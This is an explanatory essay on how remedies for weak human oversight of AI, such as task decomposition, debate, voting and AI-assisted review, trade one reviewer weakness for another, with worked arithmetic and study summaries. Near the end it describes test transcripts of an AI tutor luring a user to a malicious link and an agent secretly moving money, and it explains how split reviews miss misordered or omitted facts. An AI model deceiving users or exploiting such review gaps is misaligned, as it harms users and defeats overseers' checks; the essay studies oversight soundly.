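# How remedies for weak human oversight of AI create new weaknesses

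## What a reviewer lacks, and what a remedy changes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A reviewer is the person who must accept or reject a piece of AI work, or rate it for training.

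Some of this checking happens before anyone uses the system. Developers of language models pay people to compare the model's answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), passes the raters' blind spots on to the language model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a robotic hand that researchers tried to train to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images and could not tell a hand moving towards the object from a hand moving into their line of sight. They rewarded both, and the system learned the wrong movement.

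Reviewers also approve finished work, as when a lawyer signs off on a contract an AI system drafted or an engineer accepts AI-written code. And they monitor agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own, such as running programs and searching files. The person monitoring an agent reads its trace (the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasons) or waits for an alert, and can halt the agent.

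Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites alongside this an older definition, which is how to make effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models. A reviewer facing a system that is better at the task could study one answer for a month and still not know whether it is right, while a reviewer who is only short of time could judge any one answer but has too many to get through. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity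 of what people must evaluate as causes of the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of work will overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems produce anything experts cannot understand. They discuss AI-written research code, and evidence from software firms fits their view. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, found that developers using AI opened 23 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague must review), while the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. They found no statistically significant gain in completed software. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor sells AI code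 review and has an interest in that answer. Software is also a favourable case for the argument because its reviewers are mostly experts. Reviewers who are not experts may well find the work too difficult before there is too much of it.

### Five shortages

Time is the easiest shortage to measure. Each verdict takes some minutes, so the number of items or verdicts a review requires determines how much goes unchecked. Pay can make this worse. Companies often pay raters by the example, as *Open Problems* points out, and that rewards cutting corners.

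More time does not give a reviewer domain knowledge. Someone who knows no pharmacology can reread a claim about drug interactions all afternoon and still be unable to judge it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, but it treats the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on them even with perfect information and extended time.

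Depth is the number of dependent reasoning steps that a reviewer must hold together to reach one verdict. Forty unrelated sums have high volume but hardly any depth. A forty-line proof in which every line uses the one before requires only one verdict but has a depth of forty, and a reviewer who can follow any given line may still lose track of the argument by the end. Too little knowledge and too much depth are easy to confuse, because both leave the reviewer saying "I can't tell", but they call for different help. A glossary, for example, doesn't help a reviewer who understands each line but has lost track of the argument.

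Reviewers can run out of attention even when they have plenty of time. Oversight often means long stretches of passive watching, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people do this badly because they cannot sustain vigilance. They add that organisations make this worse with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output.

Independence is the least familiar of the five. A reviewer is independent to the extent that the verdict does not rely on the system under review, or on another system with the same faults. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a potential dependency trap in which people want AI to extend their judgement into areas where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. Some workplaces are already close to this. In the survey Kerner reports, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely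 on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world".

Independence matters because two judges may have correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would predict. Suppose a reviewer and an AI checker each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20 percent get past both, so the second check adds nothing.

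According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if a sign of trouble is available to the reviewer, and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. These conditions help show where each shortage does harm. A reviewer short of time may not open the page the sign is on, and a reviewer whose attention flags may read the page and miss it. Lack of knowledge, or too much depth, can lead to a wrong interpretation. Loss of independence can interfere at any point, since an AI may be selecting the material, highlighting parts of it and explaining what they mean.

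### What each remedy trades

A remedy is a change to the review procedure meant to relieve one of the reviewer's shortages, and its side effect is a new or larger source of missed errors that the change creates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, describes the history of training methods largely as a series of remedies with side effects. Writing good answers by hand is slow, so developers have people rate AI-written answers instead. Some answers are too hard to rate, so an AI supplies critiques that point out mistakes. The rater may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, so another AI criticises the critique. The procedure is now debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. The judge has to reason about opposing arguments, which Shah and colleagues consider more demanding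 than ordinary rating, and people have limited patience and attention for it.

The table lists the main remedies and the direction of each effect, but not its size, which depends on the task and on how people carry out the remedy.

| Remedy | What the reviewer now does | Relieves | Strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task (decomposition) | Gives many small verdicts in place of a large one | Depth | Time, attention |
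| Debate | Judges a point that two AIs dispute | Time, depth | Attention, independence |
| AI assistant | Reads an AI's explanation or critique beside the work | Knowledge, sometimes time | Independence |
| AI checks first (routing) | Sees only the cases the AI marks as doubtful | Time | Independence, knowledge |
| Summary | Reads a shorter AI-written version | Time | Independence |

Routing demands more knowledge of reviewers because it sends them the cases an AI finds doubtful, which are likely to be hard for people too. Reviewers are less independent whenever an AI stands between them and the work. With an assistant, this usually takes the form of overreliance, where the reviewer follows the AI when it is wrong on a case they would have judged correctly alone. Splitting the work preserves independence only if people choose the pieces and check them all. If an AI proposes the split, the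 reviewer relies on it to have left nothing out.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with two methods that train automatic evaluators. It finds that the three shift the burden of evaluation in different ways, and calls it premature to rank them for agents in production.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A reviewer can mistakenly pass faulty work (a missed error) or flag sound work (a false alarm). Counting only missed errors is misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything has none.

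Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the matter with signal detection theory, a framework for describing how people pick out a signal from noise. They separate sensitivity, how well a reviewer can detect errors, from response bias, how readily the reviewer reports an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

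where H is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, F is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who flags 80 percent of faulty items and 20 percent of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.68. One who flags 50 percent of faulty items and 5 percent of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.64. The first reviewer catches far more errors, but the two are almost equally good at telling faulty work from sound; one of them is just quicker to object. A remedy that moved a reviewer from the second pattern to the first would look like a large improvement to anyone who counted only the errors caught, when all it had done was make the reviewer more suspicious.

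More suspicion may still be appropriate, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When an AI looks for people on a railway line, a false alarm may cause unnecessary braking and a delay, whereas a miss can cause a death. But *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier work in which false alarms often damaged people's performance and their trust in the machine more than misses did. It suggests that this may not apply when people can see every object and every AI mistake. A false alarm in training teaches a model to avoid a good answer, and one in the approval of finished work means that somebody has to look again.

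Because errors are usually rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are errors. If 4 items in a batch of 100 are faulty, a reviewer who flags 5 percent of the sound ones will raise about 5 false alarms.

### Comparing procedures at equal cost

Most review procedures catch more errors if the reviewer spends longer on them. An experiment that gives a new procedure twice as much time as ordinary review therefore measures the effect of the extra time along with that of the procedure. In practice, developers work with a fixed supervision budget, as Shah and colleagues put it, and they expect that even good oversight techniques will need too many resources to apply to every action of a powerful system. A more useful experiment would give both procedures the same amount of reviewer time and compare the errors they catch and the false alarms they raise.

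Whether an assistant is worth using can depend on how much time the reviewer has. One that takes 15 minutes to learn may be a waste in a half-hour review but well worth it over a week.

Suppose a reviewer must accept or reject an AI-written report that rests on 64 claims. A careful check takes 10 minutes per claim and the reviewer has 240 minutes, so they can check 24 claims and must leave the other 40 unchecked.

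The report contains three errors. One is a wrong figure that a careful check would expose. Another is a mistake that only a specialist would see, and this reviewer is not a specialist. The third is a contradiction between two other claims, each plausible on its own.

If the reviewer picks 24 of the 64 claims at random, the chance of catching the wrong figure is 37.5 percent. The specialist mistake is equally likely to be picked, but the reviewer will pass it anyway. To catch the contradiction, the reviewer must pick both conflicting claims, which happens with probability 24/64 × 23/63, or about 13.7 percent, and then remember one while reading the other. On average, the reviewer catches at most about 0.5 of the three errors.

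A reviewer who hurries, spending 5 minutes on each claim, can check 48 claims, or 75 percent. If a hurried check exposes the wrong figure with probability p, the chance of catching it is 0.75 × p, which is higher than the careful reviewer's 0.375 only if p is above one half. False alarms also use up the 240 minutes, and each one that takes 10 minutes to settle means one fewer careful check.

A new procedure that always finds the wrong figure but takes 640 minutes of the reviewer's time is no better than the unaided reviewer, who would find it just as reliably in the same time.

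## Splitting the task: easier checks, and more of them

Decomposition splits a task into smaller subtasks, repeatedly if needed, and combines their answers. It helps a reviewer who can follow each line of a long proof but not the whole. However, it requires many more judgments, each of which could be wrong.

### Split, answer, combine, repeat

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed decomposition as a way to train AI systems on tasks too large for one person to do or to judge. One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. Nobody can tell by looking which design will serve a city better, and waiting for the results could take ten years. So a person splits the question into smaller ones about how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. These questions split again.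 Cost, for example, divides into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and estimating construction cost starts with finding comparable projects. Copies of an AI system answer the small questions. The person then combines the answers into a verdict, which also requires value judgements, such as how much disruption a saving is worth.

Training repeats this in a loop that Christiano and colleagues call iterated amplification. At first the AI answers at random, so the person answers the easiest questions alone, and the AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into pieces that the AI has learned to answer, and the AI learns from the combined answers. If all goes well, the person working with several copies of the AI always does a little better than one copy alone, so the AI always has something to learn.

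This approach assumes that a person coordinating several copies of an AI can do better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, but their experiments do not test the assumption. They used five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and replaced the person with a hand-written program for splitting each problem. The AI learned almost as quickly this way as it did from correct answers. They acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

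Training schemes also need only a small gain from splitting a task. If ten copies of a model working together do 10 percent better than one, that is enough for training, however inefficient the arrangement. A reviewer with 240 minutes has to take that inefficiency into account.

Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who does not know the big picture. It called this approach factored cognition. Ought (2019) then moved its experiments from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation. Breaking down evaluation matters most to a reviewer, who has to decide whether to accept work that already exists.

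Splitting a task can multiply the work quickly. *AGISF Week 4*, notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, describes a thought experiment in which someone who knows no theoretical physics has 15 minutes to answer a hard question about it. They fail, so they get 100 assistants with 15 minutes each, and then each assistant gets 100 assistants of their own. Two rounds of splitting one question therefore take 10,101 people and about 2,525 hours of work. The notes add that some tasks must happen in sequence, so extra people cannot always shorten them.

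### The arithmetic of a tree

The earlier AI-written report that rests on 64 claims could be organized as a tree. Its conclusion would depend on four main points, each main point on four smaller points, and each smaller point on four claims. This tree has b = 4 branches at each split and d = 3 levels of splitting, so it has b^d = 4³ = 64 leaves, which are the claims.

Checking the leaves is not enough. Four true claims may fail to support the point above them, so somebody has to check every join as well: 16 joins where claims support smaller points, 4 where smaller points support main points, and 1 at the conclusion. The total is

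1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

which comes to 85 checks. No single check involves more than five statements, so the depth of each verdict is small. The volume is 85 verdicts where the reviewer used to owe one.

A reviewer with 240 minutes for 85 checks has less than three minutes for each. Splitting may well make a join that quick to check, since the reviewer only has to compare a point with the four statements under it. But each leaf still takes ten minutes however the argument above it is arranged, so checking the leaves uses up the 240 minutes before the reviewer has looked at any joins. Splitting saves time at the leaves only when it turns a hard claim into easier ones.

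If each verdict independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 85 are right is 0.99^85, or about 43 percent. One more level of splitting would bring the number of checks to 341 and lower that chance to about 3 percent. These figures assume that reviewers are as careful with the last verdict as with the first, which tired reviewers will not be.

The effect of those wrong verdicts depends on how the reviewer combines them. A natural rule is to reject the report if any check fails. Under this rule, a sound report has a 57 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If a report has one faulty claim, the chance that the reviewer misses the fault when checking that claim is still only 1 percent, however many other checks there are. Adding pieces therefore mostly adds false alarms, which the reviewer has to spend time settling. Reviewers under pressure may start to ignore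 lone alarms and so let real errors through.

Debate avoids many of these checks because the judge follows only one branch. Judging every branch requires each check to be more reliable.

### Three votes on every check

The standard repair is to have three people or systems make each check independently and to go with the majority. If each is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

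3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each check independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority verdict of three checks has about a 0.03 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 85 verdicts are right rises from 43 percent with single checks to about 97.5 percent with majority verdicts, and the number of checks rises from 85 to 255. Running the third check only when the first two disagree gives the same result with about 172 checks on average, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two match.

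The calculation assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently. But three checkers may all misread the same ambiguous sentence or lack the same knowledge, and three copies of one AI model have learned from the same data. The table shows the effect on the 85-check tree if each checker is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but some of those mistakes come from a cause that misleads all three at once.

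| Share of each checker's errors that all three have in common | Error per check after voting | Chance that all 85 verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 97.5% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 90% |
| One half | 0.51% | 65% |
| All | 1% | 43% |

With one tenth in common, even an unlimited number of voters could not raise the chance above about 92 percent, because additional voters make the same mistakes. In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer uses 255 checks but gets only the reliability of 85 checks.

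Voting can also make things worse, because it strengthens whichever verdict is more common, right or wrong. The report in the example contains a mistake that only a specialist would see. If non-specialists pass that mistake 60 percent of the time, a majority of three passes it about 65 percent of the time, and a larger panel would pass it more often still. *AGISF Week 4* mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs even though strong players were coordinating them. One game is thin evidence, but it fits the arithmetic in suggesting that adding voters is a poor substitute for knowledge most of them lack.

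### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how far splitting and voting can go when AI systems do all the work. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the leading language models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

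The MAKER system splits the puzzle into single moves. For each move, it makes a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and supplies the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the system passes to the next call. No call includes the full history of the game, so the model never has to read a long, confusing record.

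For each move the system collects several answers, and an answer wins once it is three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 per move for answers of ordinary length. At that rate, a system without voting has practically no chance of a perfect million-move run. A lead of two votes gives about a 35 percent chance, and a lead of three gives about 99.9 percent, provided that errors are independent. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks are not much more expensive per step than short ones. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

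To make errors more independent, MAKER discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and asked again. Among answers longer than about 700 tokens, the error rate was around 10 percent, because a model that became confused tended to keep going in circles. Such answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they mattered because they clustered on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole run. Counting long answers and repairing badly formatted ones led to many more such moves, and discarding the suspect answers reduced the number.

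One move took 18 votes to settle. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, both competing wrong answers come from the same mistake. The model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk when the top disk was disk 2. The right answer won because it was the most common. If the misreading had been more common, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

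The puzzle is about as favourable a case for decomposition as there could be. The prompt contains the strategy, so each move follows from a simple rule, and everything needed to choose it fits in a few lines. The system can compare two answers exactly, without deciding whether two differently worded judgements mean the same thing. The researchers also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure error rates in advance and choose the lead accordingly. They concede that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they were testing whether models can carry out a long plan reliably. They leave open how to find a good split, though they did let AI agents propose and vote on splits in a preliminary experiment with long multiplication, which also has exact answers. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

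No person judged any of these moves. A human panel spending one minute per vote, with the minimum of three votes per move, would need about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work for one person. MAKER is therefore good evidence that machines can handle the volume of checks when the pieces are simple and a rule settles each one, but much weaker evidence for cases where the pieces still need a reviewer's judgement.

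### Errors that splitting brings into view

Most real tasks do not come with a strategy in the prompt, so someone has to split them, and increasingly that is another AI. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SheetMind*, built an AI agent for spreadsheets and measured what each part contributes. A planning layer splits the user's instruction into subtasks, a second component carries out operations on the spreadsheet, and a third checks each operation afterwards. The researchers ran the agent on 221 benchmark tasks with and without the planning layer, under the same step limit.

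| Outcome (GPT-5 mini, 221 tasks) | Without planning layer | With planning layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct file | 59.7% | 58.4% |
| Plausible but wrong file | 35.3% | 23.5% |
| Visible failure, such as an unfinished subtask | 5.0% | 18.1% |

Splitting the task left the share of correct files almost unchanged, but it removed 31 wrong files that looked plausible and added only 5. Most of the 31 became visible failures instead. This helps reviewers a good deal, because they can easily see that a spreadsheet is unfinished, whereas a finished one with a wrong total may go straight into somebody's budget. But the user now gets an unfinished result in nearly one task out of five, and someone has to finish it.

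The size of the pieces also mattered. In the spreadsheet experiment, the planning layer seemed to help with formulas, which often take a sequence of operations, and to hurt with pivot tables (summary tables that a single command creates), though the numbers for each type of task are small. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agent's high-level commands with basic operations such as selecting and filling cells, it passed only 18 tasks, and the unedited file would have passed all of them too. This looks like the opposite of MAKER, where the smallest possible steps were the cheapest. The difference is probably that MAKER's model had a rule that turned tiny steps into a solution, while the spreadsheet agent had to work out for itself how hundreds of small edits would add up to a chart.

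A checker also has to judge each piece by the right standard. In one version of Chen and colleagues' system, the checking component judged after every operation whether the whole subtask was complete. It gave a negative verdict 76 percent of the time, and 95 percent of those verdicts followed operations that had run successfully, because later steps remained. The version they kept checks only whether each operation achieved its own purpose, and it gives a negative verdict 4 percent of the time. They made two smaller changes as well, so the new standard does not account for all of the difference. People who review pieces could easily make the same mistake and reject a sound piece because it does not complete the whole task.

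Splitting a task can also help a reviewer by making an AI's explanation a better guide to how it reached its answer. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, but the answer may not depend on it. A reviewer who checks every line may be checking a justification made up to fit the answer. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

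*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) compares ordinary chain of thought with factored decomposition, in which the model splits a question into subquestions, answers each in a separate context that omits the original question, and then uses the subanswers to answer the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates subquestions about when each band formed and answers 1996 and 2004, which a reviewer can look up.

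One study tested a single model on 1,200 questions from four sets. Inserting a mistake into the written reasoning changed the final answer for 9.6 percent of questions with a chain of thought and 33.6 percent with factored decomposition, so the answer depended much more on the written steps with the latter. When the prompt included a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a chain of thought and by 9.2 points with factored decomposition, probably because the model never saw the suggestion while answering the subquestions. The methods did not clearly differ under another kind of bias, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A.

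Decomposing the reasoning lowered accuracy from 86.0 to 81.8 percent. The model got 18.2 percent of questions wrong instead of 14.0 percent, so the reviewer has 30 percent more errors to find. A reviewer who would have caught no errors by reading a chain of thought must catch about 23 percent of them by reading the decomposed reasoning just to end up with as few errors as before. That seems achievable when the steps are dates that anyone can look up. But no people checked the reasoning in this study, and the dependence that makes a step worth checking also makes one wrong step more likely to make the answer wrong.

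### People judging one step at a time

An experiment by Ought (2020) comes closest to the reviewer's own situation, because people gave the verdicts and each saw only a piece. An Ought employee read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The employee then built a small tree of argument, supporting the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another employee read the review and added quotations that undermined each step.

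Each participant saw one step, a few hundred characters long, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step. The main claim counted as true only if every step passed, the same rule as in the 85-check tree. The analysis covers 2,722 judgements across 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Participants could do no better than guess when they saw only the main claim, but they did better with the trees. At the most favourable settings for combining judgements, the two-level trees passed 1 of the 25 false claims and rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. Few missed errors and many false alarms are to be expected when one failed step is enough to reject a claim.

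These settings make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose them after seeing the data. Choosing settings the same way gave 55 percent accuracy for participants who had seen no evidence. At a middling setting, the two-level trees scored 59 percent, and their d′ fell from about 1.5 to under 0.5. Ought treated the results as exploratory and reported these weaknesses itself.

In the same experiment, one-level trees, in which quotations support the main claim directly, reached 65 percent accuracy with about 7 judgements per tree. Two-level trees scored 4 points higher with about 32 judgements per tree, but Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. No group of ordinary judges read the whole review, so the experiment cannot show whether splitting the task worked better than simply reading the one-page text.

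Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, even those whose claims were false, so a majority vote would have kept this bias. The best setting for two-level trees instead failed a step, in effect, whenever its most sceptical judge put it below about 23 percent. This catches errors that most people miss, but it also lets one careless or contrary judge reject a step, which helps explain why so many true claims failed.

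Ought then examined individual trees under the middling setting, where the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the twelve rejections, mistakes by the person who built the tree contributed substantially, so a true claim can fail because it was split badly. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, and together they seemed to support the claim. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

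Overly complicated steps also contributed to eight of the nine. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make their own claims and breaking complicated steps into simpler ones. These changes would mean larger trees and still more judgements, but Ought had not yet tried either.

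## Errors that no single piece shows

Besides adding verdicts, splitting work can hide errors, as when missing evidence misled Ought's judges. A reviewer can judge every piece correctly and still accept faulty work, because the fault lies in how two pieces relate, in something the split left out, or in the step that combines the answers.

In the 64-claim report, the two contradictory claims each pass their own check. A reviewer working through the tree sees two claims side by side only when both support the same smaller point, which is true of 96 of the 2,016 possible pairs. If the contradictory claims sit at random places in the report, the chance that the reviewer sees both in one check is under 5 percent. The reviewer may still notice the contradiction higher up the tree if the points there are detailed enough to reveal it. Comparing every pair directly, at a minute each, would take more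 than 33 hours.

A dishonest writer can use this gap deliberately. Many tools that compare a text with its source split the text into atomic facts (statements too small to split further) and verify each one separately. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes deceptive texts that contain only true statements, in an order that suggests the wrong causes. For example, if a text puts "the minister resigned" before "the newspaper published the documents", the resignation no longer looks like a result of the publication, though both sentences are still true. The paper's remedy is to check the order of events as well as the facts, but a checker would need a further test for every other kind of relation between facts.

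Omissions can also mislead. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of the facts lost when several language models discuss a news story, finds that it matters which facts are lost. Even if many remain, they can mislead when the missing ones are caveats, constraints or counterevidence.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting claims mixed because the gains in accuracy come with added noise. It found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim into atomic claims preserves its truth, and even a split that did so could lose what the original implied. Results are better for arithmetic. VeriFin, a system in the survey that checks financial claims against filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

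### A novel in two hundred pieces

OpenAI ran an early large test of splitting tasks into pieces, with people as the judges. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to write a summary. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, at once.

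A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, around 200 per book. The model summarised each passage, then summarised its own summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Most books needed three rounds of combining. At each step the model also saw its summaries of earlier parts of the book, so it could follow the story. Raters wrote sample summaries and chose between pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers used these choices to train the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

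Raters judged each summary only against its direct input, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level of the tree and the model's own summaries at every higher level. This made the work feasible, since labelling a whole book would have taken over 50 times as long as labelling one step. Wu and colleagues estimated that the human time spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

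This saving would not carry over to a reviewer who has to approve one particular summary. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries of it about 1.5, so checking all 200 passages of one book would take around 13 hours, as long as reading the book and summarising it. Splitting saved time because the raters sampled steps from many books and the model generalised from them. Models trained only on the opening section of each tree did about as well on whole books as models trained on all of it.

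Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's final summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5, but on average they were clearly worse than the human ones. Whole-book ratings were also well below those for every kind of single step.

Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors that accumulate at each level. Part of it probably comes from what the raters knew, since only the whole-book raters had read the book and could mark a summary down for a mistake inherited from the level below. A rater comparing a summary with its direct input would rate a faithful copy of that mistake as accurate.

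Such a mistake can start with one ambiguous passage. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A rater who had only the passage could reasonably have accepted that reading, and every later summary that faithfully repeated it would have looked correct too.

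A mystery novel may mention an object in chapter two that turns out to be decisive in chapter thirty, and a summary of chapter two that is good on its own would leave it out. Wu and colleagues also describe a love or resentment that builds through many small hints, each too minor for a chapter summary, though together they form a main theme of the book. A rater could correctly approve every chapter summary, and the theme would still be missing.

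The researchers had considered letting raters consult the original text and use the lower summaries only as a guide. They thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but it required models that could read more text, and it would have complicated their software and made the raters' work harder. Raters also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so a weak lower level made judgments of the summaries above it less reliable. The tree does let anyone who doubts an isolated statement in the final summary trace it back to its passage, but to find the mistake about the marriage proposal, they would have to read beyond that passage.

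### A split that lost the question

In the book study, a fixed program chose the pieces. When an AI chooses them, it can also leave out the question that the reviewer has to answer. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets on general knowledge, science, long texts and deception. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered every question, and so did several non-experts from a pool of more than 420 recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. On average, the AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than the people.

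The researchers tried splitting the items where the AI was least confident into subtasks. GPT-5 mini divided each item, answered the subtasks and stated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where that confidence was below 0.8, and GPT-5 mini then combined all the answers. Items had 8.86 subtasks on average, and 20 percent of these went to people, though these averages include pilot rounds. The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, and choosing whose answer to use based on confidence.

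Xu and colleagues report results as percentages, and some of the changes look dramatic, such as a 25-point rise on QuALITY, which asks about long stories, and a 41.7-point drop on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. The percentages come from very few items, so the table shows the number of correct answers instead.

| Type of question | Items | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
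|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (finding and linking facts) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception detection (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Over all 122 items, people did worse with subtasks than without them, and worse than the AI alone. The 10-point gain on FACTS Search amounts to two questions. The gain is at least plausible, because those questions combine several linked facts that a person can look up separately. On QuALITY, only 0.5 percent of subtasks went to people and the result was the same as the AI's own, so the improvement over unaided readers mostly reflects the AI's answers.

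On GPQA, the number of correct answers fell from six out of 12 to one. Even if every changed answer went from right to wrong, luck alone would produce a change that one-sided about one time in sixteen. The unaided score may also be too high because the correct answer was always the first option, though Xu and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. They did find a plausible cause in the questions. The one still answered correctly was a chemical synthesis with a natural order of steps, while the others involved several expert constraints at once. On some of those, the AI answered every subtask with confidence of at least 0.90 and sent nothing to a person, yet the final answer was wrong.

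The deception result is much harder to attribute to luck. Participants read transcripts of an AI assistant and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5 mini split the judgement of this transcript into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks concerned spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The AI answered all 14 confidently, so no person was involved. Neither set included a subtask on whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.

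The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero points, but its appendix shows that accuracy fell from nine correct answers out of 17 to zero. When the AI answered the whole question at once, the majority answer from 20 attempts was correct for 14 of the same transcripts. About one transcript in three in the full sets was honest, so a procedure that called everything innocent should have got some right. The score of zero suggests that the combined answers may not have addressed the question at all.

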